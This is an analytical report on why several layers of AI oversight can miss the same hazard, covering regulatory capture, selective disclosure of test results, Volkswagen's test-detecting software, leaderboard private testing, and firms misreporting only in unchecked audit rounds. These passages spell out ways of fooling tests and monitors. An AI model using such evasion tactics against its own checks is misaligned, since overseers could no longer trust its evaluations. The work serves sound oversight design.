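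Overseers could partly avoid the problem by having someone plant known hazards in test systems and count how many get past every layer. That person would know where the hazards were, and so would notice when every layer missed one. However, Littlewood and colleagues warn that test results predict later failures only if the tests resemble real use, including how often each kind of input occurs. Hazards planted at random would show only how the overseers perform against random hazards. To learn about contested cases, the testers would also have to try to find and exploit the overseers' weak spots, as a developer might.

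### Parameters that shift when the rules change

Even a complete and accurate record describes how people behaved under the rules of the time. Economists faced the same problem when they used past data to compare government policies. They fitted a model's parameters to the data, changed the policy in the model, and read off the predicted result. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected that this procedure assumes the parameters will stay the same under the new policy, an argument that became known as the Lucas critique. A new policy can change the parameters because they reflect decisions by households and firms, which depend partly on what those households and firms expect the government to do.

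One of his examples was the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Models fitted to past data implied that a government could keep unemployment lower by accepting higher inflation. Lucas explained the data differently. A seller who sees the price of his goods rise doesn't know at first whether all prices are rising. He takes part of the rise as a sign that his own goods are worth more, and produces more of them. If the government keeps inflation permanently higher, sellers come to expect it, and production returns to its usual path. The models had roughly predicted the early stage of that period's inflation, but not the worse combinations of inflation and unemployment that followed.

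Lucas accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasting. Forecasters regularly adjusted them to fit recent errors, which allowed for gradual changes in the parameters. But a good forecast under existing policy is no evidence that the model can predict the effect of a different policy. Similarly, a β for AI oversight might correctly predict next year's joint misses under present rules and still be wrong about the effect of a new requirement.

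For example, a government institute might develop a new test and give it to all three layers in the earlier example, where p and β were both 0.1. When the institute tries the test on past systems, it finds half of the hazards that a shared cause had hidden from every layer. An analyst would predict that making the test compulsory will reduce the joint miss rate from 0.0107 to 0.0057. But the developers of those past systems had never seen the test. Once it is compulsory, some developers may adjust their systems until they pass without removing the hazard. If this happens with half of the hazards that the test would have found, the joint miss rate falls only to 0.0082. If it happens with all of them, the rate stays at 0.0107.

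The forecast would stay useful for a while if developers took time to adapt, but Lucas warned against relying on such a delay. For example, people who know that a tax increase is temporary expect their income to recover, so they immediately spend a larger share of what they have left. He also argued that responses are easier to predict when a government announces and explains its rules than when it makes a series of unexplained decisions. In oversight, clear rules make developers' responses easier to forecast but also help developers prepare for the checks.

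An analyst who accepts the critique would replace the fixed β with a function β(r), where r is the set of rules in force. Estimating this function requires data collected under several sets of rules, or a model of how developers decide. To predict whether β will rise or fall, the analyst has to go beyond the critique and find out what developers stand to gain and which responses are open to them.

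β can also change without any strategic behaviour. Littlewood raises the possibility that efforts to improve individual components remove their separate faults but leave the faults they share. In that case β would rise as the components improved. The same efforts might instead remove both kinds of fault, and he found little hard evidence either way. In the earlier example where all three layers halved their own mistakes, p fell from 0.1 to 0.055 and β rose from 0.1 to 0.18. An analyst who combined the new p with the old β would predict a joint miss rate of 0.0056 instead of 0.0101.

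### When past failures overstate joint misses

An actor with limited resources may be able to influence only some of the layers. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a physical attack on two distant computer servers. An enemy who lacks the resources to attack both at once makes them less likely to fail together, which shifts the correlation between their failures towards negative values.

The same can happen with overseers. Suppose a developer can mislead one of three layers, chosen at random, and that layer then always misses the hazard. The other two keep their usual miss rate of 0.1 and β of 0.1. Each layer's overall miss rate in such cases is 0.4, because it has a one-in-three chance of being the target and otherwise misses one hazard in ten. With p = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the beta-factor formula predicts a joint miss rate of 0.087. The true rate is 0.0181, the chance that the two remaining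 layers both miss. Even assuming complete independence gives 0.064, which is too high.

The developer's interference has still made a joint miss more likely, since the rate would otherwise be 0.0107. A β can therefore be too high for contested cases even though those cases are more dangerous than ordinary ones. The example also depends on the other two layers working separately from the one the developer misled. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an intruder might break into one server and cause damage there that corrupts all the others. Similarly, if two overseers rely on a third one's report, misleading the third may be enough to make all three miss.

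Deterrence can also make past estimates too high, because the risk of being caught leads some developers not to try. In the record with 5% contested cases, the pooled estimate of the joint miss rate was 0.0085. If heavier penalties turned four out of five contested cases into ordinary ones, the true average would fall to about 0.0064. But this assumes that the remaining contested cases are like the earlier ones. The developers who still try may be those with the best chance of success, so β could rise among these cases even as their number falls.

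Publicity can have the opposite effect from hidden misses and make the estimate of β too high. A disaster that every overseer failed to prevent may lead to an inquiry, while nobody may record a hazard that one overseer missed and the next one caught. If investigators knew of all 20 joint misses in the earlier example but only 60 of the 180 other misses, they would calculate a β of 20/80, or 0.25. For three layers, they would predict a joint miss rate of about 0.025, more than twice the true figure.

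The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause makes either all components fail or none, so its estimate can also be too high, even after an analyst has corrected it for strategic behaviour.

### When the claim of optimism holds

Several biases in the same direction can produce a much larger error than any one alone. In the record with 5% contested cases, suppose that only a quarter of joint misses were discovered, but all other misses were. The recorded β would fall from 0.0775 to about 0.021, and the predicted joint miss rate for three layers would fall from 0.0085 to 0.0030. The true rate in contested cases would still be 0.060, twenty times the prediction.

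An estimate from past failures is likely to be too low for a contested case if the actor can get the hazard past every layer and the record either is mostly ordinary cases or omits many joint misses. If the actor also knows which hazards the layers tend to miss, the recorded p is too low as well, and raising β alone will not correct the estimate. A rule change adds to the error only if developers respond in ways that make joint misses more likely than the analyst assumed.

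The claim that β is systematically too optimistic has much less support for ordinary cases. Pooling them with contested cases makes the estimate for ordinary cases slightly too high (0.0085 in the example, against a true rate of 0.0059). Hidden joint misses or a growing overlap between the AI models that overseers use could still make the estimate too low, but neither requires a strategic actor.

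## Lobbying and regulatory capture across several overseers

A developer that wants to get a hazard past every layer of oversight need not persuade each one separately if they all depend on the same legislature, experts or standards. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

### How one actor can reach several bodies

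A legislature can weaken all the overseers it funds by keeping their budgets small. This can happen through neglect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had bipartisan support, yet Congress has not given the bureau enough money to enforce them properly, and the bureau still relies on outdated computer systems. Ball thinks Congress might underfund an AI regulator in the same way. A developer that wanted weak oversight might then only have to discourage legislators from increasing the regulator's budget.

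Legislatures can also override the rules of lower levels of government, which lawyers call pre-emption. If three American states each required a review before release, one federal law could remove all three requirements.

Overseers often hire from the same small group of experts, and officials who hope to work in industry have a reason not to offend potential employers. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts about this "revolving door". One interviewee compared AI with the nuclear industry of the 1950s, because few credible experts are independent of the industry and would stay out of it after a government job.

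Regulators who know less than the companies may also defer to them without any corruption, which Ball considers especially likely in complex technical fields. If a government institute and a regulator both ask the same company's engineers how to test a system, they may end up with the same blind spot. (A company can also control which evidence overseers see, but its advice can mislead them even when it hides nothing.)

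Finally, when several bodies share a standard, lobbying to weaken that standard can affect all of them at once. Wei and colleagues describe industry attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by raising the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. A higher threshold would exempt some models from the stricter rules no matter which body enforced them.

### Why a small industry can outbid the public

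The economic theory of capture goes back to George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants, and that the regulation then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists before him had often assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers have identified him with the idea ever since.

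According to an essay in ProMarket (2021), his explanation draws on the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. Producers are few, well informed and organised, while consumers are many and mostly unaware of the rules. Producers can therefore more easily share the cost of lobbying, funding political campaigns, and rewarding politicians with jobs when they leave office.

Suppose a weaker testing rule would be worth 4 to each of five developers, and a successful lobbying campaign costs 10. (All the figures for influence in this section are invented.) No developer would pay for the campaign alone, but all five gain if they pay 2 each. The public might lose 100 from the weaker rule, but if a million people share that loss, each loses only 0.0001, which is too little to justify reading about the rule. The developers could therefore succeed even though the public would lose five times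 the 20 that the rule is worth to the developers.

Another ProMarket essay praises Stigler's article but says that his most famous claim, that regulation generally serves the industry, goes too far. His theory is also usually associated with established firms that want strict rules, such as licences, to keep out competitors. This kind of capture may raise prices without causing overseers to miss more hazards. Several overseers are more likely to miss the same hazard when an industry obtains weaker rules or enforcement, or none at all.

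### What it costs to sway separate bodies

Suppose a developer would gain 20 by releasing a system with a serious hazard. Three bodies review the system, and any one of them can stop the release. Swaying a body costs 8, and a swayed body always misses the hazard. Swaying all three would cost 24, more than the developer would gain. Swaying two would cost 16, but the third would still catch the hazard nine times out of ten, so the expected gain from release would be only about 2. The developer therefore sways none of them, and with a miss rate p of 0.1 and a β of 0.1, the joint miss probability stays at 0.0107.

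Now suppose one budget committee funds all three bodies and can make them drop the relevant test. If swaying the committee costs 10, the developer gains by doing so, and all three bodies miss the hazard.

With a prize of 30, the developer no longer needs the committee, because even the 24 for three separate bodies is worth paying.

| Developer's prize | Joint miss probability, separate bodies | Joint miss probability, shared committee |
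|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0107 | 0.0107 |
| 20 | 0.0107 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 |

More generally, let V be the prize, m the joint miss probability without any influence, c_i the cost of swaying body i, and s the cost of swaying whatever the bodies share. Swaying all of them pays if

V × (1 − m) > the smaller of (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n) and s

With these figures, the threshold is a prize of about 24.3 for separate bodies and 10.1 for the shared committee.

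If no past prize had exceeded 24, the record for the separate bodies would show p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, with no sign that both parameters jump to 1 above the threshold, for example at a prize of 30. In reality, developers face different costs and may misjudge them, so the joint miss rate averaged over many developers would rise gradually with the stakes.

Separate bodies offer more protection if attempts at influence can fail. Suppose each attempt works 80% of the time and the developer has to pay for all three in advance. The developer then gets the hazard past all three only about 55% of the time, and trying is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 44. For the committee, the threshold rises only from about 10 to 13, because the developer needs just one success.

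Having several overseers offers less protection if influencing one makes the next cheaper to sway. A lobbying firm can reuse its arguments and contacts, and a regulator may be reluctant to object after two others have approved. If the first body costs 8 to influence and the other two cost 4 each, the total is 16, and a developer who stands to gain 20 will pay it. This resembles Littlewood and Strigini's example of an intruder who finds one defect that opens all 13 name servers.

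### Separating regulators to prevent secret deals

In the cost example, a developer has to pay more because there are more bodies to sway. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can also make collusion easier to prevent, because each regulator then has less power to make a deal. The regulators in the model serve their own interests and may offer to hide what they find in return for payment. A government can prevent this by rewarding honest reports at least as well as the firm would reward silence.

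In a much simplified example, hiding one regulator's finding is worth 10 to a firm if the other regulator has found nothing, but only 4 if the other has also found a fault. A single regulator who did both jobs would know which case applied and could sometimes demand 10. A separate regulator doesn't know what the other has found, so he can ask for at most 4 if he wants to be sure the firm will accept. A reward of just over 4, rather than 10, is then enough to keep him honest.

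The result depends on regulators making only what Laffont and Martimort call safe offers, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. In the example, a regulator willing to risk refusal could ask for 10 and report honestly if the firm refused, so a reward of 4 would not stop him from asking.

The model describes explicit deals, whereas influence over AI oversight is more likely to work through friendly advice or the prospect of a job. In the example, separation works because neither regulator knows what the other has found. Not sharing findings could reduce safety, however, because overseers who share them may catch hazards that each would miss alone. Using a related model, Martimort found in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (1999) that having two regulators reduces the extra profit a firm earns from its private information but makes resource use less efficient.

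Outsiders can provide a further check. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) considers a regulator who may side with the industry, and a public hearing where advocacy groups can challenge the proposed rule. How much the hearing helps depends partly on how well the groups do their job. In the cost example, a group that could get a court to restore the dropped test would be a fourth body for the developer to sway, and the budget committee does not fund it.

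### The regulators and the operator at Fukushima

Nuclear power, the industry for which Fleming developed the beta-factor model, provides a documented case. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan and knocked out most of its backup power, and three reactors melted down. The flooding of the generators and switchgear was a textbook common-cause failure.

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made in its 2012 report and attributed it to collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. TEPCO feared that new safety rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it resisted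 them through the power companies' trade federation. The regulators, who had committed themselves to the view that nuclear plants were safe, were reluctant to write new rules. The main regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

The operator and the regulators were separate layers, and both knew of the flood risk, but neither acted in time, so this was a joint miss. Better analysis of the risk would not have been enough to prevent it, because the people who received the analysis had reasons to delay.

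The case shows that capture can defeat several layers of oversight even in an industry with strong technical safety methods, but not how often it does so. Investigators study disasters, and a regulator equally close to its industry may go decades without one. Besides the industry's effort, the commission found that the regulators' public commitments and the ministry's role in promoting nuclear power discouraged action.

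### What AI policy experts reported in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, most of them with Americans who worked in government, research or civil society. They approached nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The experts most often chose these six:

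| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from respect for technical skill or social standing | 7 |
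| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

Most of these channels can affect several overseers at once. For example, if companies convince policymakers that regulation would let China win an "AI arms race", every agency may face pressure to be lenient. Some experts also worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the agenda for later regulation.

Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, the kind of capture Stigler is best known for. None suggested that companies were trying to change the institutions that regulate AI, so the study offers little support for the idea that developers were working through something like the shared budget committee. Most did not think that American AI policy had been captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had.

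The counts show which channels these experts considered important, but not how strong the channels were, and the list may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also cite public records. According to the campaign group Public Citizen, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023, 77% were with industry. Access on this scale gives companies opportunities to influence policy, but the figures don't show what policymakers would have decided without it.

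### News reports and public comments since then

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms include lobbying, political donations and the revolving door, but also breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, both of which can happen without influencing a regulator.

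The frequencies depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a discussion forum for researchers, but in only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The two people who read each article also often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, before discussing their disagreements and agreeing on final labels. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list is useful for deciding where to look, but their conclusion that capture is an emergency needs other evidence.

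American agencies usually have to invite public comments before issuing a rule, which gives companies an open and fairly cheap way to reach many of them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, from ten federal agencies, to see whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone.

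The study found that 38 of the 779 organisations that commented accounted for about 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, so a few organisations may have unusual influence over the evidence. They don't all want the same thing, though, since they include civil society groups and universities as well as companies.

Commenters who cite fewer sources do not necessarily have less influence. Tran and colleagues could not measure the comments' effect on regulators, partly because many of the proposals have not led to rules. They cite earlier research on other subjects that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also seek influence through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

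### When influence counts as capture

Companies have tried to shape several recent AI laws. Birhane and colleagues say that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, written with industry participation, became weaker with each draft until protections for human rights were optional. They also point to delays to Britain's AI bill and to an American executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal state laws by itself. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have backed a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies that favour the industry.

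Developers sometimes support regulation too. Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said some companies may support such laws because they care about public safety, while others may want rules that match what they already do, which would spare them new costs and force competitors to catch up.

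None of these examples establishes capture. Wei and colleagues require both a policy against the public interest and evidence that industry influence produced it. For the European code, an investigator would have to show that the earlier drafts served the public better and that companies' efforts, rather than legal or practical objections, caused the changes. For the British bill, they would have to rule out other reasons for delay, such as a crowded legislative timetable. Anthropic's support for the California law would matter only if the company had obtained a weaker law than the public interest required. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who similarly warns that a rule can match a group's preferences even if that group has not captured the regulator.

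The first condition is often harder to meet, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, encouraging innovation and protecting privacy. A rule that speeds the release of useful systems may serve one goal at the expense of another. Companies also accuse competitors of capture, so these accusations can be self-serving.

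An analyst who only wants to estimate how often overseers miss the same hazard needs less proof that lobbying was the cause. If three overseers adopt a standard that omits an important test, all three may miss the same hazard, whether a lobbyist persuaded them or they made an honest mistake. Motive matters more for predicting future misses. An omission may persist by accident, but a company that benefits from it has a reason to defend it and to look for another if someone corrects it.

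### Whether more bodies make capture harder

Ball uses the theory of capture to argue against giving one government agency control of AI. He describes such an agency as a chokepoint that many groups could lobby, including lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies who fear competition from AI. He proposes that the government instead authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers who chose to join the scheme would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their systems. Ball thinks competition among these bodies would reduce the problems of a single regulator but not eliminate them.

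Competing bodies protect against capture differently from successive reviews. If each of three bodies can stop a release, a developer in the earlier example has to pay 24 to sway them all. If it needs approval from only one, it can pick the cheapest and pay 8, or perhaps less if that body is eager for customers. Ball's scheme includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and its resistance to capture by developers depends heavily on them.

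Splitting one regulator into several on the same total budget may not make them harder to lobby. If a single well-staffed regulator would cost 24 to sway, and each of three smaller ones would cost 8, swaying all three would still cost 24. The smaller regulators might also have fewer experts of their own and rely more on the industry's. If their duties overlap, each may leave the work to the others, a possibility that the political scientist Michael Ting has modelled.

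In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) doubts that new AI laws are the answer, because large technology companies are likely to shape them. He prefers general laws on matters such as fraud and injury, which courts develop case by case. One lobbying campaign would probably have less effect on many judges hearing separate cases than on a new agency. But most such cases begin after someone has been harmed, so they deter careless releases rather than stop a particular one.

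The case for overlapping bodies is strongest when each can stop a release and they don't share a source of money, staff or standards. In the cost example, a fourth body with its own funding would raise the cost of swaying them all from 24 to 32. If the same committee funded the fourth body too, the developer could still sway all four for 10.

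## Selective disclosure to overseers who share their evidence

Three oversight bodies with separate budgets, staff and standards can still miss the same hazard if they all judge a system by evidence that its developer chose. A developer that practises selective disclosure shows overseers favourable results and withholds the rest, without having to lie to or pressure any of them.

### Why silence should count as bad news

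In separate articles in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described conditions under which withholding evidence does not work. Suppose a developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. (All figures for developers and their reviewers in this section's examples are invented.) The developer can withhold the score but can't falsify it. It wants overseers to think as well of the system as possible, and the overseers know the score exists.

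If every developer kept quiet, overseers would assume the average score, 50. Developers with scores above 50 would then do better by revealing them. Once they do, a silent developer must have a score below 50, so overseers assume 25, and developers with scores above 25 reveal theirs too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to reveal it. Economists call this process unravelling.

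In practice, people may not be suspicious enough of withheld information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had players in a laboratory game guess a number that another player could reveal or withhold. The guessers knew the other player had the number, but still guessed too favourably when that player withheld it.

Unravelling also stops early if overseers can't tell whether evidence exists, a case that the accounting researcher Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose a developer has a score with probability q and otherwise has nothing to show, which it can't prove. Overseers who hear nothing can't assume the worst, because some silent developers have no score. Developers with scores below some level t therefore stay silent, and t is also the average score that overseers infer from silence. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 100,

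t = 100 × √(1−q) / (1 + √(1−q))

If q is 0.75, t is about 33 and half of all developers are silent. Half of the silent developers have no score, and their systems would average 50. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17, so the silent group averages about 33. A developer hiding a score of 5 benefits because every overseer treats its system as a 33. If q rises to 0.99, t falls to about 9. Overseers can therefore limit selective disclosure by finding out which tests took place, even before they know the results.

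### Ten tests and one pass

A developer that can repeat a test has even more room to choose. Suppose an unsafe system passes any one run of a safety test with probability 0.2, and the runs are independent. The developer runs the test ten times and shows overseers a single pass. It fails to get one only if all ten runs fail, so its probability of success is

1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89

If three reviewers rely on that pass and don't know about the other runs, all three wrongly approve the system with probability 0.89. If each had run an independent test, all three would have approved it with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. In the beta-factor model, the developer's choice of evidence raises p from 0.2 to 0.89 and β from 0 to 1.

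| Test runs by the developer | Probability that it can show all three reviewers a pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.99 |

A pass provides almost no evidence of safety when the developer runs many tests and shows only the best result. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and that safe systems pass a single run 90% of the time and unsafe ones 20%. A reviewer who sees a pass and believes the developer ran one test would put the chance that the system is unsafe at 18%. If developers always run ten tests and show the best result, the correct figure is 47%, because nearly every system can produce at least one pass.

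The example assumes that luck plays a large part in each run. If runs on the same system tend to agree, the developer has fewer distinct results to choose from. If ten runs were worth only four independent ones, the developer's probability of success would be 0.59. But the reviewers' own tests would also tend to agree, so the chance that all three approved the system would be higher than 0.008.

### Emissions tests and cable certificates

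Volkswagen misled regulators in many countries by giving its diesel cars software that could recognise a laboratory emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software let the emissions controls work fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the violation public in September 2015, and Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

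Running the standard test in more laboratories would have produced the same good results. Researchers at West Virginia University tested cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In a 2014 report for the International Council on Clean Transportation, they found that two Volkswagen models that had passed in the laboratory exceeded the emissions limit by factors of about 5 to 35 on the road. Regulators could already examine the cars directly, but they needed a test that the software was not designed to detect.

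In 2013 South Korea's nuclear regulator found that four reactors had safety-related control cables with forged test certificates. The cables carry signals to the control room during an accident. World Nuclear News reported in *New component issues idle Korean reactors* that an employee of a testing company had altered a failed result from a Canadian institute. The regulator also confirmed that two reactors nearing completion had the same cables, according to The Korea Times in *2 more nuclear reactors pulled out of service* (2013). Each of the six reactors had about 5 kilometres of them. The cables had failed nine of 12 tests that simulated a loss of coolant, according to the environmental group Bellona (2013).

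Redundant safety channels that all used the defective cable could have failed together in an accident. A β calculated from operating records would not have included this shared cause, because the cables worked in normal conditions and no accident tested them. Neither the operator, which installed the cables, nor the regulator, which allowed reactors to run with them, had detected the forgery by then.

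A tip-off led to the discovery. World Nuclear News' *Korean reactors cleared for restart* reports that the regulator let three of the reactors restart after the operator had replaced the cables. Nobody knows whether the old cables would have failed together in an accident. The problem persisted even as the risks of forgery became better known. In October 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit* reported 718 counterfeit bearings at four South Korean nuclear plants, many of a grade directly linked to safety.

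### Who pays pollution auditors in Gujarat

Firms can also influence evidence by choosing who collects it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must send the regulator an annual report from a private auditor, whom the plant traditionally chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the estimated cost of collecting and analysing the samples. This suggests that some auditors did not take all the readings they reported.

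The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecks.

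Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as below the legal limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new ones. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

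When rechecks are random, falsifying more results raises the chance that at least one of them will be rechecked. If each plant independently has a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsifies readings at ten plants has an 89% chance that at least one of those plants will be rechecked.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes only as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, a plant could secretly pay an assigned auditor for a good report. Without random assignment, an auditor would still gain business from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional rechecks. They also found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own.

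The auditors in Gujarat could enter a plant and measure its pollution, but an AI reviewer who sees only the results a developer provides may approve an unsafe system even if the reviewer is honest, independent and well paid.

### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. Visitors enter a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March.

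Choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to raise the published score even if all the versions are equally good. The size of the gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation but gave inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the result came from an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated scores varied, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, makes the same objection and distinguishes choosing a better version, which is a legitimate use of testing, from choosing one that scored well by luck.

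Singh and colleagues also entered one model twice under different names. It received scores of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. The margins of error were about plus or minus 20 points, so Arena was right that this was ordinary statistical noise. But a developer that can publish only the higher score benefits from that noise. Two versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, although some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

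Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Singh and several co-authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, while Arena was defending its own methods. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response did not address how a company could test dozens of versions of a model and quietly drop all but the best.

Under Arena's policy, updated in April (Arena, 2026), a developer can still test several versions privately, receive the results alone and withdraw a model. If the developer later releases a version it has tested, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These votes are a fresh test, so they gradually remove the effect of luck. However, the public still doesn't learn how many versions the developer dropped or how they scored.

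If overseers can't find out how many attempts a developer made, they can ask how many it would take to undermine the evidence. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) applies this idea to claims that one model beats another. The answer depends on how strongly the hidden versions' scores are correlated. In the cases Yang and Chen examined, choosing the best of 27 related versions required the same correction as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

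The same question applies to a safety test. If an unsafe system passes a test one time in a hundred, a developer could make five hidden attempts and still have less than a 5% chance of passing at least once. With the earlier test, which an unsafe system passes one time in five, the chance of passing exceeds that limit on the first attempt.

Some rankings have bigger weaknesses than hidden testing. Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models on another leaderboard were too small to be statistically convincing, even without any hidden attempts. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that top leaderboard scores tend to be too high even when developers hide nothing, because ranking by noisy scores favours lucky models.

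### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities often need the developer's permission to test a system before release, and sometimes to publish what they find. METR, a non-profit evaluator, disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR said that none of the other reports on its website had required such approval, and attributed the requirement to the sensitive information that OpenAI had shared. Developers can therefore gain more control over publication when they give evaluators deeper access, though the requirement isn't evidence that OpenAI removed anything from the report.

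A developer that can block unfavourable reports can undo the benefit of separate tests. Suppose three evaluators each run one independent test on the unsafe system from the earlier example. If the developer blocks unfavourable reports and the regulator accepts any favourable one, the system is released with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. If the regulator saw all three reports and blocked the release if any test failed, the probability would be 0.008.

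A regulator who knew that three evaluators had tested the system, but received only one report, could infer that the other two were probably unfavourable, so unravelling would work again. Developers could make selective disclosure harder by announcing every outside evaluation when it begins, even if the results have to stay confidential.

Central payment might help less here than in Gujarat, because an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still fear losing access to its next system. A legal right to test would address that fear more directly than a change in who pays.

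### Reporting under repeated audits

When overseers keep checking a system after its release, the developer can also choose when and how to misreport. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, built a computer simulation of this problem. In each of 12 rounds, a firm reports a measure between 0 and 1 and the number of cases behind it, n. The auditor checks some of the rounds and flags a report if

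|reported value − true value| > 1.96 × √(reported value × (1 − reported value) / n)

The right-hand side allows for chance variation. For a reported value of 0.5, the allowance is about 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100.

Burnat and Davidson identify two ways a misleading report can escape detection. In a coverage failure, the firm misreports only in rounds that the auditor doesn't check. In a granularity failure, the firm uses so few cases that the misstatement fits within the allowance. For example, an overstatement of 0.05 passes with 100 cases but not with 1,000.

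They tested several remedies against these tactics. The table shows when the auditor first caught the firm, with rounds numbered from 0 to 11.

| Firm's tactic | Check every third round | Same checks, and require 500 cases | Check every round after a suspicious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always overstate by 0.05 | Round 2 | Round 2 | Round 4 |
| Overstate only when it knows there is no check | Never | Never | Never |
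| Overstate and cut the cases from 1,000 to 100 | Never | Round 2 | Never |

Requiring a minimum number of cases prevents the granularity failure, but it would also flag an honest firm that has few cases to report. If a firm always overstates, extra checks after a suspicious gap halve the misreporting in unchecked rounds. They do nothing against a firm that reports honestly whenever it expects a check, because no suspicious gap appears.

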